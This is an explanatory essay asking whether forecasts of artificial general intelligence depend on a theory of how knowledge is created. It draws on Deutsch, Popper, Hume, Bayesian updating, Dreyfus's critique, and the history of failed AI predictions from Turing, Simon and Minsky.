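# Do predictions about machine intelligence depend on a theory of how knowledge is created?

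## What is the claim, and what does it mean to create knowledge?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with the general intellectual abilities of a person. People have argued about when it will arrive for about as long as electronic computers have existed, and they now use surveys, charts of computing power and test scores, and theories of how minds work to support their arguments. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), thinks most of the forecasts are wrong because the forecasters have a mistaken epistemology, or theory of what knowledge is, how it grows and how people find the errors in it. He also uses "AGI" more strictly than most people do, for a program that can create new explanations of anything explicable. The popular rival view is that a machine with enough data and computing power will come to understand things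 without anyone having to settle the philosophy first.

Imagine two people, Ruth and Tomas, looking at a chart of how successive AI models scored on a set of hard science problems. The scores rise from 30% one year to 55% the next and 80% the year after. Ruth expects AGI within a few years. She thinks that learning, in people as well as machines, means extracting patterns from experience, and that machines are doing more of it every year. Tomas won't give a date. He thinks people learn by inventing explanations and then finding fault with them. Every problem on this test has an answer that somebody already knows, so even a score of 100% would not show him whether a system could come up with an explanation nobody had thought of. Ruth and Tomas accept the same scores but disagree about what they measure, so more scores of the same kind may not bring them closer to agreement.

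### Three claims

Arguments like this one tend to conflate three claims. The assumption claim is that every forecast of AGI assumes something about how minds create knowledge, even if the forecaster hasn't noticed. The building claim is that nobody can build AGI without a correct theory of how minds create knowledge. The forecasting claim is that no forecast of AGI is sound unless the forecaster has such a theory.

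One can accept the assumption claim and reject the other two. Suppose a brewer in 1700, long before anyone knew that yeast was alive, expects her next batch to be ready in about a week. She assumes at least that whatever fermented the last fifty batches is also at work in this one, but she can brew good beer and make a sound forecast without a theory of yeast. Ruth can likewise say that her view of AGI assumes learning from data will go on producing more general ability, but that neither she nor the engineers need to know why it does.

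The comparison with beer may not hold for AGI, because the brewer had fifty earlier batches to learn from and a forecaster of AGI has none. Some inventions also seem to have needed a theory first. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points out that Edison developed the light bulb by trial and error, and doubts that anyone could have built the first nuclear weapon that way. Deutsch thinks that AGI, like the bomb, needs a theory first.

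The forecasting claim could be true even if the building claim is false. A laboratory might produce AGI without knowing why its method worked. That would disprove the building claim, but perhaps nobody beforehand had good grounds for expecting the success. If the building claim is true, anyone who predicts a date for AGI is also predicting the date of a discovery in philosophy.

### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

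Ruth's picture of learning has an old problem. Philosophers use the word induction for inferring general theories, or their probability, from observed instances, and in 1739 David Hume asked what justifies this. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* explains Hume's argument using his own example, bread. Every loaf of a certain appearance has nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next one to nourish them. To draw that conclusion, they have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

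Neither pure reasoning nor experience can justify the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf of bread is poisonous, so pure reasoning can't rule it out. Unobserved cases have often turned out to resemble observed ones, but expecting this to continue already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the principle in dispute. Hume concluded that people make the inference from custom rather than reason, though he didn't want them to stop making it.

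Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, recast Hume's charge of circularity as one of infinite regress. A principle of induction would be a universal statement about the world. Anyone who claimed to have learned it from experience would need a higher principle of induction to justify that inference, then another to justify the higher one, and so on. Popper thought it did not help to say only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, because that claim also needs a principle of induction to justify it.

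Many philosophers had accepted that Hume had shown that induction lacks a justification. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* describes how Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach both accepted this but looked for a way to keep induction. Reichenbach compared the scientist to a man fishing in an uncharted part of the sea, who might not catch anything but has to cast his net to have a chance. Popper drew the more drastic conclusion that science had never used induction.

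Popper held that scientists guess at theories and then test them, rather than inferring them from data. A single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, by ordinary deduction, but no number of white swans can establish it. Popper called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", meaning only that scientists had tried hard to refute it and had so far failed. He did not think this made the theory true, or even more probable.

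Popper left the question of where the guesses come from to psychology, because he held that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He went on to how people test ideas once they have them. A philosopher of science can perhaps set the question aside, but someone who wants to build a mind has to answer it, because the program would have to produce the guesses itself. Elton notices this mismatch, which means that even a reader who accepts everything in Popper has no design for AGI from it, nor much idea of how hard it will be to find out how guesses are produced.

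Popper later summed up the growth of knowledge in a four-part scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives as

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory proposed to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from the theory, and P₂ is the new problem that results. This process is usually called conjecture and criticism. The history of gravity is a fair illustration, and Deutsch discussed some of it with Naval (2023) in *David Deutsch*. P₁ was the problem of why the planets move in ellipses. Kepler had found that they do but could not explain why, which bothered Galileo so much that he rejected the finding. Newton's tentative theory was a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and elliptical orbits follow from it.

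In error elimination, critics look for contradictions inside the theory, ask whether it has any testable content, compare it with its rivals, and check the predictions they can deduce from it. Criticism of Newton's theory led to a new problem, which was what it could mean for a force to act instantly across any distance. Einstein's theory, which has no such force, was a tentative answer. This problem could not have come up before Newton proposed his force, so P₂ is a different problem from P₁ and, with luck, a better one.

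Popper's scheme starts from a problem rather than an observation because people always rely on some theory to decide what to look at and to interpret what they see. *The Reach of Explanations* (Deutsch, 2011) begins with the night sky, which looks to the naked eye like a few thousand glowing dots, while an astronomer would describe stars, spheres of incandescent gas many light years away. People got from the dots to the stars by guessing, not by looking harder at the dots. Around 450 BC, Anaxagoras guessed that the stars were distant suns, and only people who already had that guess could start checking it.

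Popper accepted that if theory gets into every observation, then the observations that refute theories are fallible too. He compared accepting them to a jury's verdict, which the members reach by agreement and a later court may overturn. On this view, science has no certain foundation. Popper likened it to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop driving when they judge that the piles will hold for now.

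### Explaining and predicting

Popper counted a theory as scientific if a possible observation could refute it. But a storyteller can make refutable predictions about gods and ghosts without turning the story into science. Deutsch told Naval that Popper didn't concentrate enough on explanation. For Deutsch, the purpose of science is to explain what is there, how it works and why. Testing predictions matters because that is how physicists test explanations. He adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without ruining the explanation.

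Deutsch (2009) uses the seasons as an example in his lecture *A new way to explain explanation*. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is periodically sad. The myth would predict winter on the same date if it named another goddess, or anger instead of sadness. A storyteller could also change it to fit new facts. If a traveller reported that the far south has its summer while Greece is freezing, the storyteller would only need to add that Demeter grieves over one half of the world at a time.

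The modern explanation, by contrast, is that the Earth's axis tilts at about 23 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the sun. In June the northern half leans toward the sun, so sunlight strikes it more steeply and for more hours of the day. In December it leans away. One can adjust the angle slightly, but the rest is geometry. The explanation also implies, without further assumptions, that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons and that the sun does not set at midsummer near the pole. If the traveller had reported that winter comes to the whole Earth at once, no adjustment of the tilt would have saved the explanation.

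Elton distinguishes two ways in which the myth is easy to vary. We can change its details without changing its predictions, and we can change its predictions to fit whatever happens. He also asks whether Deutsch has rediscovered Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the theory with fewer parts. Deutsch says he has not, since "Demeter did it" is about as simple as a theory can be. A more serious worry is that nobody had formalised "hard to vary" when Elton wrote. Enough additions and subtractions can turn any explanation into any other, so the phrase has meaning only relative to a class of permitted changes, and choosing that class takes judgement. People usually agree that the Demeter myth is easy to vary, but they might not agree on which of two rival accounts of how a neural network learns is harder to vary.

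In *Rational Prediction*, the philosopher Salmon (1981) tells a story that distinguishes predicting from explaining. A physicist on a plane waiting to take off asked a boy with a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy said backwards, but the balloon moved forwards, as the physicist had predicted. Salmon remarks in a footnote that the boy then knew what would happen but still didn't know why.

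The balloon moves forward because the air in the cabin piles up slightly toward the rear as the plane gathers speed, and the denser air pushes the lighter balloon the other way. Suppose the boy had watched ten take-offs and never learned this. He could have won the Scotch as reliably as the physicist, but he could not have said how the balloon would behave in a cabin with no air in it. Deutsch calls the explanation's advantage "reach", meaning that an explanation often holds in places where its inventor never looked. In ordinary cases the boy with ten take-offs is no worse off, which is why people can do a lot with prediction alone.

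Deutsch nevertheless distrusts predictions that come with no explanation. He told Naval that when someone announces the world will end on a Tuesday, he wants to ask why Tuesday and not Wednesday, and the prophet soon runs out of answers. Ruth's forecast is better because she has a chart. But if she only draws a line through her three scores and reads off a fourth, she is doing trend extrapolation, extending a measured pattern without explaining why it holds. That may well be good enough to predict next year's score on the same test, but AGI is more like the cabin with no air, a case outside anything on the chart.

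### Bayesian updating

Ruth may reply that she never claimed to be certain. She gives her view some probability and revises it as results come in. The standard way to do this is Bayesian updating. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

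Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system has learned a general method for some kind of physics problem, rather than only memorising worked solutions. The system then solves a problem that was not in its training data. She estimates that a system with the method would do this 90% of the time, and that a system without it would do so 30% of the time, because the problem happens to resemble a solution it memorised. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would have the method, and 18 of those would solve the problem. Of the other 80, 24 would solve it anyway. So 18 of the 42 successes would come from systems with the method, and Ruth's probability rises from 20% to about 43%. A second success of the same kind, independent of the first, would raise it to 69%.

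Tomas can do the same sums. If his prior is 2%, the two results raise it to about 16%. If he thinks memorising works as well as understanding on problems like these, he will put 90% in both places and his estimate won't change. The theorem doesn't show whether he or Ruth is right. Their theories of learning affect the numbers they put in, which is a small example of the assumption claim.

In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch told the podcaster Joe Walker that he objects to "Bayesian epistemology", the idea that science consists of raising one's credence in true theories and lowering it in false ones. He does not dispute Bayes' theorem itself. He regards Bayesian epistemology as a numerical form of induction. Part of his case is a condensed mathematical argument that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s, which Deutsch says other people have not accepted.

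Popper had a simpler reason for refusing to rank theories by probability. The more a theory asserts, the more ways it can be wrong, so a bold theory is always less probable than a cautious one, and scientists want bold theories. Refutation fits into the Bayesian scheme. If hypothesis H rules out the observed evidence E, then P(E | H) is zero, and the new probability of H is zero too. Popper and Bayesians disagree about whether passing a test gives a theory any support. Both sides can accept that the calculation compares hypotheses people have already written down and does not produce new ones.

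### A request to state one's theory

Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, ask more directly than anyone else that forecasters state their philosophy of knowledge so that others can criticise it. They complain that participants in the AGI debate rarely say what they think knowledge is, and so can make the wildest predictions without saying what AGI would require. In their view, someone who sides with Popper should admit that a key ingredient is missing, because nobody can yet say how people create new explanations or criticise them. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive once AI has enough data and computing power should say so and defend that belief.

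Velthoven and Marcus are firmly Popperian. They describe a hypothetical program that learns to tell cats from dogs using thousands of labelled photographs, in which nearly all the dogs are sitting on grass. The program may then treat every picture with a green background as a picture of a dog. They consider this pure induction, because the program derives a general rule from particular instances without an explanation, and they regard Bayesian methods as induction under another name. They say that people learn what a dog is through explanations.

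Much of the argument depends on that last statement, but they give no evidence for it. The example is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that a program can draw a bad rule from lopsided photographs but not what a different program might draw from better material. They further conclude that AI cannot produce new explanations by itself. This is a factual claim about the systems of 2024, and what later systems have done can count against it.

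The request still stands, because it depends only on the assumption claim. At one point Velthoven and Marcus seem to abandon even that claim, when they remark that it is more realistic to suppose there is *no* underlying philosophy in the current debate. But a person can assume something without having thought about it. Ruth may have no opinion about Hume and still draw her line on the chart as if the next stretch will be like the last. The request applies equally to Tomas, whose refusal to give a date depends on a theory that is itself open to attack.

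### Why rely on a theory that has survived?

Philosophers have attacked Popper's account for decades. Imre Lakatos challenged one of Popper's favourite examples. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and Galle looked there and found Neptune. Popper counted this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, and kept Newton's theory. Scientists seldom drop a large theory over one failed prediction, and Popper allowed that in practice they are often right not to.

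Norton thinks Popper gave the most responsible answer to Hume available in the 1930s, but that it was still wrong because science is thoroughly inductive. His best evidence is Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which contains hardly any predictions. Darwin gathered many facts about living things, argued that natural selection explained them better than any alternative, and took this as a reason to think the theory true.

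One could read that as a point in Deutsch's favour, since Darwin was looking for explanations, but Norton classes it as induction. Part of the dispute is about how much the word covers. Older writers often used it only for generalising from counted instances, such as concluding from many white swans that all swans are white. Many philosophers now use it for any inference that goes beyond the evidence, including inference to the best explanation. The claim that a machine cannot reach theories by induction is much easier to believe if "induction" has the narrow meaning.

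The main standing objection, which Salmon pressed hardest, concerns how to choose a theory to act on. Suppose one theory says that bread nourishes people, and another says that bread nourishes people until the end of next year and poisons them afterwards. Every loaf so far is consistent with both, so nobody has refuted either. There are endlessly many theories like the second one, and they disagree about the future in every possible way. Popper answered that a hungry person should act on the theory that has best survived criticism. But he also insisted that corroboration is only a report on past performance and has no bearing on how a theory will perform in future. Salmon could not see how such a report gives anyone a reason to choose. If corroboration is evidence about the future, then choosing by it relies on induction after all.

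Popper's ally John Watkins replied that it is rational to act on the better corroborated theory because the agent has nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that the agent has plenty of other options, such as tossing a coin or picking the theory with fewer letters. Popper himself replied that nobody should *rely* on any theory, but that people have to act, and he knew of nothing more rational than to prefer the one that fares best in critical discussion. Salmon thought a believer in fortune cookies could say much the same if no method can be shown to do better than any other. Henderson agrees that deduction alone seems insufficient to guide practical decisions.

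Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence really came from his belief in an orderly world. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) gives the Popperian answer that the world's regularity is another conjecture, which people may keep as long as it stands up to criticism. A commenter there, Peter D. Jones, pointed out that adding the premise that past regularities will continue makes the step from past cases to future ones a valid deduction, but the result looks a lot like induction with its premise stated explicitly.

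Deutsch's test helps us reject the theory that bread will turn poisonous at the end of next year. There is no reason given for why this would happen then rather than in March, so the date is as easy to vary as Demeter's mood. We can reject many other silly theories in the same way, even if no observation has yet refuted them. The harder question is why the future should conform to explanations that are hard to vary. Deutsch told Walker that people do not need to justify knowledge in order to use it. His critics think this doesn't answer the question, while his supporters think the question demands a justification that nobody, including Ruth, has ever been able to provide.

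The forecasting claim has the same difficulty. A Popperian who tells Ruth that a trend gives her no reason to expect anything has to say what reason a well-tested explanation would give her. If the answer is that the explanation has held up so far, she can say the same about the trend on her chart.

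## Did early forecasts of thinking machines fail because of their theory of thinking?

Like Ruth, several leading computer scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had a run of good results, but their forecasts were wrong by decades. This gives the forecasting claim some support if they were wrong because they misunderstood thinking, but much less if they only underestimated how much computing power they would need.

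### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would choose wrongly at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

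Turing's theory was that a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, and that this would be enough to imitate a mind in conversation. He estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might write the program by hand if they discarded nothing. He preferred to write a simpler program, something like a child's mind, and then educate it, partly through reward and punishment.

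Nobody had such a program by 2000. Turing thought a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would be enough, and an ordinary home computer had that by then, but his figure was probably far too low. The chatbots that can keep up such a conversation date from the 2020s, and even a small language model, with a billion parameters, takes up about 16 billion binary digits at a common level of precision. Engineers train these models on huge amounts of text instead of writing their replies by hand, which is loosely what Turing recommended.

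### Simon, Newell and Minsky

In 1955 four researchers proposed the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh think this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time (*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, 2014). The organisers had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and intelligence looked like another such problem. But the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, enough for a few pages of text. Expecting machines like that to think meant assuming that the human brain wasted most of its processing.

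Herbert Simon went further in November 1957, in a lecture he wrote with Allen Newell and gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. By then, he also predicted, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

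Simon and Newell thought of problem solving as a search through possibilities. In a typical chess position a player has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. No player can check them all, so players need heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing which lines to follow. Simon and Newell believed that brains and computers both do this by manipulating symbols. As evidence, they had their Logic Theorist program, which had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A year after the lecture, with their colleague J. C. Shaw, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to the ones they had predicted.

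Their own chess program never played well. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in 1960. According to AGIRecord, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. No computer had produced an important new theorem by 1967. The prediction about psychology came closest, because many psychologists began to describe the mind in terms borrowed from computing. Simon set no date for the claim about the whole range of human problems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which revisits the lecture, judged that computers were still some distance from it.

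Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, predicted in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. He thought the early programs lacked something different, a representation of what their complicated symbols meant, and that this was why work on translation and theorem-proving had stalled. His students at MIT therefore wrote programs containing knowledge about a narrow subject, such as the analogies in an intelligence test. On this view, a machine that understands needs a large store of facts and good rules for finding the relevant ones.

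A generation later, nobody had come close. Dreyfus (1972) had already complained in *What Computers Can't Do* that none of the promised extensions beyond those narrow subjects had appeared. He quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who thought people in the field kept wrongly assuming that once a computer could do something a little, getting it to do it well would take only technical skill. In Bar-Hillel's view, that step was much larger than getting the computer to do it at all.

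### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus compared it to alchemy. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had begun with early success and high hopes, then stalled. For example, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and the researchers had mostly learned how hard it was. Two enthusiasts had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon.

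Researchers in the field resented this, and some thought it unfair. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which includes a chapter on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties.

Besides listing failures, Dreyfus argued that the researchers kept going because they took four assumptions for granted, which he set out in his 1972 book.

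The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain works with something like on/off switches. Dreyfus thought the evidence was already against this. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but if the *rate* of firing carries the information, the brain is working with a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does, and is not a digital computer.

The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules. Dreyfus's main example against it was a chess player who reported noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended and then working out how to exploit this. Newell and Simon supposed that the player had found the rook through a search he wasn't aware of. Dreyfus asked why, if this unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player didn't keep using it until he had the best move, instead of switching to slowly and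 consciously counting out moves. Dreyfus thought the player had first "zeroed in" on part of the board because of how the whole position looked, without searching.

The ontological assumption, which is about the world rather than the mind, is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts that don't depend on the situation. Dreyfus had earlier given the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but on some days what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program can't check every fact that might matter, because it would never finish, but if it only checks a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

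The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can take the form of explicit rules, so somebody could in principle write down anything people know how to do as instructions for a machine. Dreyfus traced this back to Plato. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates demands that Euthyphro give him a standard for telling which acts are pious. Plato later held that people don't really know something unless they can state it explicitly, so a cook who goes by taste has no knowledge of cooking. Leibniz hoped to give every concept a number, so that people who disagreed could calculate who was right. Dreyfus thought researchers saw the digital computer, which follows rules without any judgement, as the machine needed to put this tradition's ideas into practice.

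Someone can give up the psychological assumption and keep the epistemological one. A cyclist doesn't solve equations to stay upright, but a physicist may be able to write equations for how the cyclist balances, and an engineer could build them into a robot. So Dreyfus has to show both that people don't follow rules and that no rules would reproduce what people do.

He had two main arguments. The first was about problems that nobody has neatly defined in advance. Before a program can search for a solution, something has to pick out the essential facts and operations. If another program does this, it too needs a way to pick out what is essential, and so on without end, unless a programmer supplies the distinction. His second argument was that the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it. A machine that must fix each meaning exactly before using it has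 nowhere to start, whereas a person can leave them all a little vague and make them only as precise as the occasion requires.

An obvious reply to Dreyfus is that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a computer could calculate everything it does. He accepted this in principle and answered that such a computer would be processing information about the chemistry of a brain and not about chess. He added that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. But if the calculation produced good chess moves, it would hardly matter to a forecaster what the information was about. The objection about time concerns computing power and does not depend on a theory of knowledge.

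The word "rules" can also mean either instructions for doing a task or the formal steps a computer follows. No programmer ever managed to write down rules for recognising a cat in any photograph. A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connections change in training, can recognise cats very well. Everything it does is arithmetic that follows formal rules, but none of those rules describes a cat. The history of the field supports Dreyfus if the epistemological assumption is that people can spell out whatever they know how to do. The weaker assumption that some digital computation can reproduce what they do has held up much better than he expected. Dreyfus noticed this difference in 1972, when he remarked that an ordinary computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that the result would be nothing like the programs Newell, Simon and Minsky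 were writing.

### How Dreyfus's own forecast turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Some of his examples | His forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Mechanical dictionaries, memory games | Programmable | Programmers managed this early |
| Simple formal systems | Checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Computers do this routinely |
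| Complex formal systems | Chess, go | Programmable only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
| Everyday, informal activity | Translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach of digital computers | Computers now do all of these, often well |

Armstrong and colleagues think that Dreyfus did remarkably well for an outsider. He said that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that ambiguity would make language very hard for computers. He was right about all three, often for the reasons he gave. They add that it would have been reasonable to ignore him at the time, because he contradicted the experts and had no relevant expertise.

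Dreyfus took his argument too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not, and that no direct progress towards an intelligent machine was possible without an entirely different, non-digital kind of computer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages at least understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, despite its ambiguous clues. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed these were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues don't accept this, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

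### Ninety-five dates

People tend to remember the forecasters who were spectacularly wrong, so famous cases may give a distorted picture. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a much larger sample. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

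Armstrong and Sotala classed the predictions by type (dates, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the problem) and by the method behind them, such as a causal model, an extended trend, a philosophical argument or somebody's authority. They put Deutsch's view that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology among the general claims. Armstrong then reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "during this century".

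Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, and their standard deviation was 26 years even with dates after 2100 excluded. Over a third of the forecasters, whenever they wrote, expected AI 15 to 25 years later, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also checked the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its end.

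They were not surprised that the experts disagreed so much. Psychologists have found that people develop good judgement on tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years gets no quick feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority. An expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, blamed a miscommunication about what the data meant,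 and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

Armstrong also compared the predictions by field. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The numbers are small, but the groups do seem to differ. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 entries, shows a similar gap. Among predictions made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. This could mean that AGI researchers know more, or that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

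AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. The six predictions in its dataset from before 1980 were unusually early even compared with the rest. But when Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The famous early forecasts may therefore reflect who chose to speak publicly as much as what the field believed.

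### What a missed date can show

Armstrong and Sotala advise readers to break a prediction into its assumptions, including any the forecaster never noticed, until both sides can agree on which ones they dispute. Many forecasters, for instance, assume that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed. They think it needs only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning hard work and money, and people can often predict how long grind will take. Others, including Deutsch, think AI needs a new insight, which is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since the nineteenth century, and ask how anyone could estimate when a proof will come.

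We can break up Simon's forecasts in the same way. Let T be the theory that thinking is heuristic search over symbols, C the assumption that computers would be powerful enough within ten years, and D the assumption that programmers could supply whatever knowledge the programs needed. Simon expected that

T and C and D → success by 1967

Success didn't come, so at least one of the three was false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Lakatos's astronomers would have been in the same position if they had failed to find Neptune.

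Later events in chess point to C. Deep Blue still relied on search, but it could examine about 200 million positions a second, while Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a human player considers fewer than a hundred before making a move. Search could therefore win at chess once computers were fast enough, although this doesn't make it a good theory of how people play. Dreyfus may well have been right about how chess masters play, but he was wrong to think a machine had to play the same way to beat them.

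In translation, by contrast, faster computers did not make programs with hand-written rules work well. Engineers got good results only after they largely stopped writing rules and instead trained programs on enormous collections of text. This is better evidence against Simon and Newell's theory, or at least against the idea that programmers could put in the necessary knowledge by hand.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools in early AI research. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model, used statistics and tried to simulate neurons. The learning school also had disappointing results for decades, in large part because it had too little data and computing power. Anyone who judged the two theories by their results in 1970 might have rejected the one that later produced good translation.

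Simon and Newell could test their theory more directly than by waiting for 1967. They recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, and compared each step with those of another program, the General Problem Solver. In one comparison they found five discrepancies. For example, the volunteer decided that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct this. Nothing in the program corresponded to that. Newell and Simon still concluded that a finite set of laws could explain such behaviour. Dreyfus objected that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. This is a fair criticism of their theory of how people think, and it doesn't depend on the speed of computers at the time.

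Dreyfus was less careful about the stagnation of the 1960s. It amounted to about ten years of work on very small computers, but he called it the most important disconfirmation ever produced of the idea that thinking consists of discrete, definite operations.

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts give some support to the claim that early forecasts failed because of their theory of thinking. Both men relied on theories that left out most of what people know but can't put into words. Turing's forecast is harder to explain this way, because his idea of educating a machine was the closest to what later worked. He was still wrong by more than twenty years, because he couldn't use that idea to work out how big the machine would have to be or how much it would have to learn. Deutsch thinks the whole field made a deeper mistake about how people create knowledge.

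## Why does Deutsch say AGI must wait for a theory of knowledge?

Deutsch described this mistake in his essay *Creative Blocks*, abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website (Oxford Martin School, 2012). He wrote that the attempt to build AGI had made no progress in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Programs for games, search and chat had improved enormously, but he thought they were a different kind of thing. Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, so he looked to epistemology to explain the long failure, which some people take as a sign that AGI is impossible.

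Seven years later Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), added an account of why training a program towards a goal won't produce a mind. Put together, the two essays make roughly this argument:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, and brains are physical objects. So some program would have the abilities of a person.
2. What sets people apart from apes, and from every program so far, is that they create new explanations.
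3. People do this by conjecture and criticism, and anything else that creates explanations must do it in fundamentally the same way.
4. Nobody can specify in advance what the output of this ability should be, so nobody can write a test for it.
5. Programmers therefore can't reach AGI by choosing a testable objective and training a program to meet it.
6. They would have to know how conjecture and criticism work, in enough detail to program them, and nobody knows this yet.

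Deutsch concludes that AGI has to wait for progress in philosophy. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he says that once people understand how creativity works, programming it will not be difficult.

### Why he thinks AGI is possible

Turing had argued that a universal computer, one that can run any program, can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. Deutsch goes further and argues that it can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes.

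He says he proved this in the 1980s using quantum theory. The blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) questions how much he proved, because the result seems to be about quantum computers and to use a broader notion of computation than Turing's. But the post agrees that AGI must be possible, for the simpler reason that if brains can think, a machine presumably can too. The philosopher John Searle suspected that the computer was only the latest metaphor for the mind, which people had once compared to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch answers that known physics implies that computers can imitate every physical object, whereas nobody ever showed that a telegraph could.

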